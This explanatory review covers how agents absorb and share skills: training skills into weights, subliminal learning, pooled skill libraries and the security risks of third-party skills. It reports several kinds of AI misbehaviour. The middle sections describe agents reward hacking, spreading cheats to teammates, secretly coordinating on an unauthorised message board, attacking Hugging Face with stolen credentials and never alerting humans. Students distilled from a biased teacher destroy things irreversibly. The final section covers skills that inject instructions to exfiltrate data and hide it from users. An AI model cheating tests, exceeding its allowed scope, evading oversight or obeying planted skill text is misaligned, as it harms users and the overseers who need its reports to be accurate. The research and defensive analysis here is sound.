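SkillRL trains its student to use skills, but the student still needs the skill library in its prompt. Lu and colleagues went further with SKILL0, which withdraws the skill text during training. On ALFWorld, it starts with six skill files, then allows at most three and finally none. Every ten training steps, SKILL0 tests the model with and without each file and drops the files that no longer help.

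With no skills in its prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version completed 89.8% of ALFWorld tasks, nearly matching SkillRL's 89.9% with skills. On questions that require searching, it scored 44.4%, compared with 47.1% for SkillRL. Removing the files gradually was important. When the researchers kept all the files throughout the smaller model's training and then removed them, its ALFWorld score fell by more than 12 points.

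Other methods are more selective about what the model absorbs. *SKILLC* (2026) retires skills based on the measured gap in results between attempts with and without them, rather than on a fixed timetable. *SIRI* (2026) trains the model only on actions from attempts in which a skill improved the result, then discards the skills.

A gap of zero can mean that the model has already absorbed the skill or that it can't do the task even with the skill, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Gain*. They tested a published rule that retires skills with no measured gain, using one task per skill. The rule retired more than half of the skills that added nothing because the model couldn't do the task. Their own method tests the model without the skill and counts a high score as a sign of absorption only if the skill helps another model on the same task. The results differed between models,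 so a skill that one model no longer needs may still be useful to another.

### New training can erase old skills

Adding a file to a library leaves the other files unchanged, but further training changes weights that earlier skills depend on. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided 100 skills into five groups and trained Qwen3-8B on one group after another. The model had to produce a complete plan of tool calls that exactly matched the correct one.

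After training on one group, the model scored 77% to 84% on it, depending on the training method. When training moved on to the next group, the score on the earlier one fell to zero within six to ten steps. The model still retained some of what it had learned. At one point when it failed all 408 test requests, adding the name of the correct skill to each request raised its score to 69.9%. The name reveals part of the answer, but the original model scored zero with the same hint. With more training on the new group, the hint became less effective, and with the SKILL0 method it stopped working.

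Qiu and colleagues avoided most of this loss by training a separate adapter for each group and then leaving it unchanged. A simple text classifier chooses the adapter for each request. The average score was 66.0%, within 1.9 points of a method that keeps old examples and retrains on them. Like a skill library, this arrangement depends on retrieval, and the model fails if the classifier picks the wrong adapter.

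### Files and training compared

| | Skill file | Adapter | Distillation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to make | Writing and testing text or code | A short training run, or one pass through a trained hypernetwork | Teacher trajectories (up to 3,000 for Kang and colleagues) and a training run | Practice and training (about 30 hours on eight H100 processors for Xia and colleagues) |
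| Speed of passing it on | Seconds | Seconds, once it exists | A training run for each different receiver | A training run for each different receiver |
| Can a person read it? | Yes | No | Only the trajectories | Only the skill texts and attempts |
| How to undo it | Edit or delete the file | Unload the adapter | Restore the old weights, or unload the adapter if training used one | The same as for distillation |
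| Which receivers can use it? | Any agent that can read the file and has the necessary tools | Only the same base model | Any model that its owner can train, if the trajectories are text | Any model that its owner can train on the tasks |

Files suit facts that change. If Leeds switches to kilowatt-hours, someone can correct `meter-report` by editing one line. If the skill had been trained into the model, someone would have to prepare new examples, train the model again and check that it had kept its other skills. A file is also the only one of these options open to a user who can't train the model. When a weak model skips steps, rewriting the file is an easier first remedy than training.

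Training makes more sense for stable habits that an agent needs constantly, since it saves context. In the Skill-to-LoRA tests, including the full text of a skill raised the number of tokens per step by 13.4% compared with no skill, while the adapters lowered it by 4.9%. These figures exclude the resources used for training, which the savings have to outweigh.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

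Reading the training data doesn't always reveal what a student model will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats.

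Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a starting model, and they explained it mathematically. In simplified form, let *Δ* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be a matrix of how strongly each output on the number task depends on each weight. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by

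```
step      = η × Jᵀ J Δ
Δ · step  = η × |J Δ|²  ≥ 0
```

where *η* is the size of the step. The second line can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the subject of the training data. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee disappears. Even with shared weights, the guarantee covers only the direction of the step, so the trait may remain too weak to notice.

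Later experiments found the effect to be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With an adapter of rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt (standing instructions) as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The rate before training was 8.9%. Adapters with a very low or very high rank transferred little of the preference, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

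Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute the conclusion that the effect depends on adapters. They produced it by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small model. They also found that teacher and student don't need to share a starting model, although the effect is usually much weaker if they don't. The table shows how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much its preference exceeded that of its matched control:

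| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median difference in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. Such a test could easily miss an effect as small as the median effects in the table.

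When Tang and colleagues trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even when the text mentions no animals. Removing these names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect.

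These experiments passed on preferences, not the ability to do a new task, but preferences can still affect how an agent works. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found this in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a Llama teacher to favour deleting files and accounts, then had it write plans for harmless tasks. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a Llama student on the rest. In a simulated environment where its actions took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions.

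The results varied widely between training runs. In a simpler test that recorded only which action the agent chose first, three Llama students chose a destructive action in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Three Qwen students trained on the Llama teacher's plans did so in 3.6%, 35.4% and 37.4% of trials, compared with 16.2% before training. Screening the plans with a language model did not reduce the effect in the Llama students. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, instead of relying on inspecting the training data.

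## What happens when many agents share what they learn?

Agents that share what they learn can solve more tasks than agents that learn alone, but they also pass on mistaken beliefs and bad habits. In systems designed for sharing, software collects experience from many agents, turns it into skills or notes, and sends the result back to all of them. The gains in tests so far are modest, mostly between 3 and 12 percentage points. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up their own shared store without permission and used it to divide work that none of them could have done alone. Experiments published that November found that one agent's cheating can spread to most of a team.

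In a shared store, each agent's work changes what the others read next, which doesn't happen when one model uses a frozen library from another.

### Pooling records from many users

A single user rarely gives an agent enough evidence to improve a skill. In the electricity example, the flaw in the check script showed up only when the company opened its York site. If ten companies used the same skill, nine of them might not open a new site for years. If they pooled their records, all ten could get the repair after the first failure.

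Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, built a system of this kind for agents that run in the OpenClaw harness. It works in a daily cycle:

1. During the day, the system uploads the full record of every user's sessions, including the tool calls and error messages.
2. It groups the sessions by the skill that the agent used. Sessions without a skill form their own group.
3. At night, a language model called the evolver reads each group and either edits the skill, writes a new one or changes nothing. The successful sessions indicate which parts of the skill to keep, and the failed ones indicate what to fix.
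4. The system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, using idle users' computers, and a model compares the results.
5. If the new version did better, every agent receives it the next morning. The system keeps rejected versions on file but doesn't give them to agents.

The nightly process *Φ* takes the common set of skills *S* and the set of trajectories *T* from all users, and produces an updated set of skills, *S′ = Φ(S, T)*. Ma and colleagues compare the grouping to a natural experiment, because the same skill succeeds for some users and fails for others. The comparison is loose because the users' tasks and computers also differ.

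They tested SkillClaw with eight simulated users over six days on WildClawBench, a set of 60 long tasks. Qwen3-Max did all the work, including the editing and checking. The paper reports four of the benchmark's six categories:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain in points | When the score rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | After night 1, with a rewritten skill |
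| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 | After night 1, with a new skill (7.27), and night 3, with none (4.55) |
| Creative work | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | After night 1, with a new skill |
| Safety | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 | After night 4, with no new skill |

Some of these gains may be due to luck. On two nights the system retested an unchanged set of skills, got a higher score and recorded it as the new best. Those retests account for the whole gain in safety and more than a third of the gain in search. The system always keeps its best result, so the reported scores can rise by chance but can't fall.

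The evolver proposed new text 19 times, and the system accepted six of the proposals, four of them on the first night. The accepted skills were mostly mundane, such as checking that a file exists before reading it. In a separate test with three requests, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% once a skill recorded the details of the computer's setup that the agent had lacked. The score for extracting deadlines from messages, which takes more judgment, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

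Ma and colleagues compared later days with the first day but not with agents that each learned from one user, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from pooling.

### Sharing edits instead of records

Session records can contain private messages or confidential figures. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the records on each user's computer and sends only proposed edits to a central server. The idea comes from federated learning, in which many devices train one model by sending changes to its weights instead of their data.

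After each task, the user's own model reads a shortened record of the attempt and writes a patch. The patch contains any files to add or replace, a list of files to delete, the score on the task and a one-sentence reason. The model is instructed to leave out values specific to that task. In the electricity example, it could send the script that compares each month with the last, but should leave out the line about Leeds. Privacy therefore depends partly on the model's judgment of what is general, although the researchers' own audit supported the design.

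An agent on the server reads the patches and keeps a table of what each client (each user's agent) can do. For three companies that prepare electricity reports, it might look like this:

| Workflow | Client A | Client B | Client C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch a wrong unit | Covered | Gap | Covered |
| Handle a new site | Gap | Broken | Absorbing |

"Covered" means the client reliably succeeds, "gap" means it has no working skill, and "broken" means it has a skill that fails. "Absorbing" means its latest patch supplies the missing skill. The server agent also records why each client fails, such as a model often misusing one tool. It then edits each library separately. For example, it might give client C's method for new sites to A as a new skill and to B as a repair, rewritten to suit B's model.

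Yang and colleagues tested this on SkillFlow, which has 20 families of tasks that get harder as they go. Three clients started with empty libraries. The comparison was with clients that learned only from their own attempts:

| Clients | Model | Learning alone | Sharing edits | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, same harness | GLM-5 (average of three) | 37.4% | 45.8% | 8.4 |
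| Three models, same harness | Qwen3.6-Plus | 36.8% | 43.4% | 6.6 |
| | GLM-5 | 37.4% | 43.4% | 6.0 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 41.0% | 4.8 |
| Three models, three harnesses | Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.8% | 48.8% | 3.0 |
| | GLM-5 | 37.4% | 43.4% | 6.0 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 38.6% | 44.0% | 5.4 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 44.4% comes from one model on one family of tasks, where Kimi went from solving four out of nine to eight. Over the whole benchmark, the mixed groups' gains amount to between 5 and 11 more solved tasks per client out of 166. The three identical clients gained the most, which fits the earlier finding that skills lose some value when they move between models. Sharing also did some harm. With edits from the other models, Kimi solved four out of eight warehouse auditing tasks, down from six.

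Tailoring mattered more than sharing as such. On five of the families, Yang and colleagues also tried giving all three clients the same skills. Converted from percentages to solved tasks out of 41, the results were:

| Model | Learning alone | One common library | Tailored libraries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

With the common library, Qwen solved no more tasks than before, and the others each solved two or three more. But 18 of the benchmark's 29 extra successes came from these five families, so tailoring may matter less for other kinds of work.

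Sharing also lowered clients' cost per solved task by 11% to 37%, mainly because their libraries stayed smaller. Those savings don't account for the cost of the agent on the server. Yang and colleagues assumed that every client is honest and didn't test what happens if one sends a harmful edit.

### Shared memory and "dreaming"

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, lets agents share notes instead of skills. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the notes are files that agents read and write with their ordinary tools. Several agents can use one store of notes at the same time, with different permissions. A company might let all its agents read a common store but let each agent write only to its own user's store. A log records which agent and session each note came from, and developers can restore earlier versions.

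A store that many agents write to fills up with duplicates and outdated notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled job that reviews past sessions and reorganises the notes. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, each dream reads one store and between 1 and 100 session records, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns that show up only across several sessions. If one agent had noted that Leeds reports in megawatt-hours and another later noted a switch to kilowatt-hours, the new store would keep only the later fact. The old store is left unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one. Developers can also let dreaming update the memory without review.

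The figures that Anthropic gives for shared memory and dreaming in these two announcements come from customers:

| Customer | Feature | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rakuten | Shared memory | 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost, 34% less delay |
| Wisedocs | Shared memory | Document checks 30% faster |
| Harvey | Dreaming | Completion rate about six times as high |

None of these figures comes with the number of tasks or a description of the comparison. Harvey's completion rate must also have been low before the sixfold increase, at most about 17%, because it can't exceed 100%.

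In *The components of agent memory* (2026), Anthropic describes its own tests. In one, recounted by 杨 (2026) in the Chinese news article *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and wrote down the wrong location for a building. It trusted the note and kept walking into the same trap. A dream compared the note with the original record of the session and corrected it, and Claude then got past that part of the game. Tidying the notes alone might not have revealed the error, because the other notes may not have contradicted it. In a store that many agents read, one such note could mislead all of them until a review caught it.

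The agents that kept more notes didn't play better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps and won one badge, while the much newer Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and won four. The models differ in many other ways, so the number of files may have had little effect on how well they played.

### The message board of July 2026

The most extensive sharing on record happened by accident, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. While looking for ways to cheat, agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal OpenAI system.

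In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened next. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

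METR sorted the traffic with text patterns:

| Type | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

The agents passed on working code, reports of what had failed, research notes and stolen login details. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that would puzzle an outsider, but other agents usually understood them at once. METR suggests that the agents already shared much of the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

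**Briefing newcomers.** About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's full notes. The founder's budget was running low, so it handed over its research by posting a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer learned from the file, for example, that another agent had already inspected one piece of source code, so it skipped that step. No person had designed this handover. The file served the same purpose as a skill file, although much of it described work in progress.

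The newcomer became the board's main organiser. Its reasoning included a plan to delegate instead of owning everything, and it later sent hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. A file could have an owner, and an agent could post "HOLD" to stop others from changing something or "VETO" to block a plan. When one owner went silent and its file disappeared, a teammate with a copy looked up how long others had waited in a similar case. The teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. At other times the rules were only a formality. One agent gave the others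 about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and some agents overwrote each other's work.

Agents picked up new conventions by copying each other and also by inventing them separately. The first agent to create a personal mailbox received no messages in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time other agents adopted it. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of the period.

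An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it can't learn from what follows, but the group could because the board outlasted every agent. Some agents therefore ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, to leave information for the rest. Organisers appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer, sometimes by pressuring them heavily.

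The group also learned from failures. Agents had noticed that their working environments sometimes restarted, and one volunteered to try to cause a restart but never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone against repeating the test. Later, agents pooled their observations of restarts, dropped a theory about memory shortages when they found counterexamples, and built an automatic log. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

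Errors spread just as efficiently through sharing. The agents had read the benchmark's published description and concluded that the grading would include a certain check, which OpenAI had not set up. Hundreds of agents spent days working on ways around it because the mistaken belief was part of what each new agent read. During the period METR studied, the agents never found the general-purpose cheating method they were looking for. METR found it hard to say how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them.

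Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in the hours before the attack joined it anyway. One gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Restraint could spread too, but METR found this rare. In one case, an agent that had found email credentials in a hacked system asked the others whether it could use them to request access to a researcher's dataset. It dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it. No agent in the records tried to alert a human.

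The investigation had several limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. METR says the unexplained redactions didn't affect its conclusions. The records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and a researcher told METR that some training had taught agents to collaborate, so the agents may have cooperated partly because they were trained to.

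### Cheating that spreads by example

The July records can't show whether agents cheated because of what they read on the board or would have cheated anyway. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of influence directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task.

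Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong. For example, a test for an addition function might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5, so every correct function would fail it. The agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. It could pass only by writing a special case for the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". An automatic check assigned these labels and accepted any code that passed the tests, even if it contained the forbidden special case.

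Agents running gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison alone doesn't prove influence, because the teams produced their own records and some problems may have led to more cheating than others. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the records. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 96% of cases, up from 44% with none. The rate for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%.

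Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

In a larger test, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Across 12 networks, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

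### Learning a method or copying a norm

An agent can learn both methods and norms from a teammate's work. It learns a method when it reads a script that converts units. If it reads that a teammate deleted an awkward meter reading and the company accepted the report, it learns almost no technique, since any agent can delete a reading, but it may adopt the norm that deleting readings is acceptable.

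Vaid's experiments partly separate the two:

| What the agent saw | Method shown? | Approval shown? | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working cheat with no source, working alone | Yes | No | 12 of 60, up from 4 of 60 |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted, but no cheat | No | Yes | 30 of 68, compared with 4 of 68 without it |
| An accepted cheat, then a line reversing the acceptance | Yes | Withdrawn | 68%, down from 96% |
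| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one | Yes | Almost never | 59 of 172 |

Telling agents about approval without showing them a method raised cheating more than showing them a method without approval. The agents also needed little teaching, since 33% of those in teams that had read the statement about acceptance cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. But agents also learn from that statement how the grading works, so it gives them more than permission. Many agents also cheat after seeing a method that the system has rejected, as the last two rows show. Vaid concludes that approval has the clearest effect but that the example itself probably contributes.

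A shared store that only labels bad work as rejected may therefore still spread it. SkillClaw withholds rejected skills from agents, which looks safer on this evidence, though Vaid didn't test removing rejected work. Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was recorded as accepted.

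The habit also carried over to new tasks. Agents solved two problems in the same conversation, the second with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Code written for the first problem's faulty test wouldn't fit the second, so the agents must have carried over something more general, perhaps the norm, the idea of making exceptions for tests, or both.

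Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the rates were then 39% and 32%. In these experiments, the habit depended mainly on the conversation itself. In the network experiment, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, perhaps because nothing there had been labelled "accepted".

Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. It is still unclear whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a permanent shared memory or training data.

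## What are the risks of installing other people's skills?

Someone else's skill can steal passwords, damage files or make the agent act against its user, because the agent may follow the skill's text as instructions and run its code with the user's permissions. Few public skills are malicious. In the most careful count so far, researchers confirmed that 157 of 98,380 were malicious, or about one in 630. Many more have careless flaws, such as exposing a password, or rely on outside software and web pages that can change after a user installs the skill. No single defense protects against all of these risks.

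### Why a skill is riskier than a document

Suppose the agent that prepares the electricity report opens two files from the internet, a supplier's guide to meters and a skill for reading them. Both contain an instruction to send the meter files to an outside address. The agent has some reason to ignore the instruction in the guide, because it opened the guide for information. But it opened the skill to follow its instructions, so there the same instruction looks like one more step in the procedure.

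*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the skill format, which doesn't separate instructions from data. Many defenses against prompt injection (text that someone plants to make an agent follow their instructions) distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, but a skill's text is already trusted. A skill can even affect an agent that never opens it, because the skill's name and description are always in the prompt.

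Scripts are a separate danger because the model usually receives only a script's output, not its code. In December 2025, the security research group Cato CTRL demonstrated this with a skill that appeared to make animated images. Its script also downloaded and ran ransomware, a program that encrypts the user's files and demands payment, while the agent received only normal output.

Earlier add-ons had less power. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, ran on the plugin maker's servers, could perform only declared operations, and had to pass a review. A skill often runs on the user's computer, with the user's access to files, passwords and network connections. Li, Wu and colleagues distinguish the actions that a skill declares from all the actions that the agent can take. The user intends to approve only the declared actions but in effect approves all of them. For example,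 a meter-reading skill might declare that it reads the meter files and fills in a template, while the agent could also read the user's email. The approval also carries over to later sessions, and often to later versions of the skill.

Deleting a harmful skill may not undo the damage. The skill can lead the agent to change CLAUDE.md or a similar file of standing instructions, and those changes will still affect later sessions.

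### How many skills are malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills that pose a risk range from 0.16% to 26.1%, mainly because some count malicious skills and others count vulnerable or suspicious ones. A malicious skill is designed to cause harm. A vulnerable skill has a flaw, usually accidental, that someone else could exploit. A suspicious skill contains something also found in harmful skills, such as a command that downloads a program, but may itself be harmless.

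Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted malicious skills. In January 2026 they collected skills from two large registries and narrowed them down in three steps:

| Step | Skills left | Share of all skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in the text or code | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 | 0.77% |
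| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

The researchers ran each candidate skill for up to a minute in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and recorded its use of files and the network. The reviewers then compared each skill's behaviour with its description. The registries removed all 157 skills that the researchers reported.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found 632 weaknesses in these skills. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md rather than in separate program files, so a scanner that checked only the program files would miss most of them. The researchers classify only 209 of the 632 as attacks that manipulate the model through instructions, so at least 323 of the weaknesses in SKILL.md must be of other kinds, such as a command to download and run a program.

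One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, each posing as a different well-known brand. Those skills contain 370 of the 632 weaknesses, so the averages largely reflect that publisher's skills.

In 110 of the skills, the attack depended on downloading and running outside code, often to steal passwords, access keys and similar secrets. Another 16 contained instructions meant to override the agent's rules or its user's wishes, and eight combined both methods. One email skill had the agent copy messages to an outsider and hide this from the user. Harmful skills can be hard to spot by reading them. One was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill of almost 500 lines, with three added lines that made the agent upload the user's files.

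The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. Liu, Chen and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious. About eight of these (1.9%) were attacks that the test had missed, which suggests about 80 among all 4,130. Another 93.2% contained code that runs only under certain conditions and didn't run during the one-minute test, but the researchers don't report how much of that code was harmful. They also didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

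Studies that only look for patterns report much higher shares. An earlier survey found risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, and a Cisco scanner rated 10.7% as critical. Neither figure separates attacks from mistakes or ordinary functions. For instance, a tool that companies use to test their own security has to contain code that resembles an attack. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) scanned 138,133 public SKILL.md files and flagged 1.75% of them. When they read the highest-scoring files, they found that most were legitimate security tools.

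The share of malicious skills also depends on the registry. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw harness. Up to 1.9% of those skills therefore contained a confirmed malicious payload, about twelve times the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues found elsewhere.

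### Leaked credentials

A skill can also expose credentials by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP registry in February 2026. They searched the text and code for credentials, ran the suspicious skills with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify the results. They found problems in 520 skills (3.1% of the sample), of which 437 (2.6%) exposed credentials by mistake and 83 (0.5%) were malicious.

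The share of malicious skills is about three times the 0.16% found in the January count, although several researchers worked on both studies. One possible reason is that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the skills by hand over several rounds of conversation, which may have triggered behaviour that a one-minute automatic test would miss.

Of the 1,371 accidental problems, 73.5% were leaks from scripts that print their settings. Programmers often make a script do this while they look for errors, and normally only they see the output, even if it includes a password. When an agent runs the script, however, the harness puts the output into the model's context window, and anyone who can question the agent may be able to get the password. In the electricity example, a script that downloads readings from the supplier could print the company's access key along with them.

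In another 107 skills, the authors had left real credentials in the code, where anyone who downloaded the skill could use them. Most authors removed them after the researchers reported the problem, but the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. Cancelling a leaked credential is therefore safer than deleting it from the file.

### What a skill brings with it

A skill with harmless files can still depend on something harmful. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the dependencies of 1,434,046 public skills and found that 36.6% depend on something outside their own folder. Online services were the most common dependency (22.3% of all skills), followed by software packages (15.5%) and other skills (8.9%). Only 1.4% have metadata fields for declaring dependencies, so a user usually has to find them in the text and code.

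Someone who reads a skill carefully can still miss its indirect dependencies, the things its dependencies need. A skill for designing websites in the style of Windows 95 lists three other skills and no packages, but those three depend, directly or indirectly, on 1,754 packages. This case is extreme, and the typical skill with dependencies has only half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones.

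Jia and colleagues also looked for warning signs along these chains. They linked 6,097 skills to instructions or code that download and run a program, 63.8% of them only through another skill. They also linked 3,413 skills to axios, a popular JavaScript package that attackers had once compromised, and 98% of those links were indirect. These links are not confirmed flaws, because many downloads are legitimate and a skill may install a safe version of axios. Confirmed cases are much rarer, with 194 skills leading to one that security companies had publicly reported as malicious, 26 of them only through a dependency.

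A dependency can also become harmful after someone has reviewed the skill. In January 2026, the security company SafeDep demonstrated this with a script that didn't specify which version of a package to install. The next time the script ran after the review, it could install a harmful version even if the skill's files hadn't changed.

Web addresses carry a similar risk. A study by the security company Manifold Security found 349 skills containing placeholder addresses (stand-ins for real ones) that now lead to scams (Ahmed, 2026, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*).

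Agents also add risky dependencies themselves. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned MCP servers they know from their training data, and that nobody is fixing the serious flaws in these servers.

### Cases from 2026

The first large campaign, ClawHavoc, was discovered on ClawHub in early February. The security company Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Li, Wu and colleagues explain that publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. The attackers chose names similar to those of popular skills and faked downloads and ratings to move up the rankings. Their skills stole passwords, access keys and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

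In June, the security company AIR tested the defenses with a skill whose files were harmless but directed the agent to a documentation page that AIR controlled. AIR submitted the skill to an open-source collection, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it, and then advertised it on Instagram. Once the skill had passed the checks, AIR changed the page to include new instructions, which were harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claims that every scanner it tried had rated the skill safe and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts.

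The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR alone. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) checked the company's account against the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub, but these records can't show how many agents used the skill. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AIR sells a firewall for AI agents, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. The weakness is real however many agents the skill reached. AIR says that 17,822 of the 142,836 public skills it scanned, or 12.5%, refer to outside instructions that could change in the same way.

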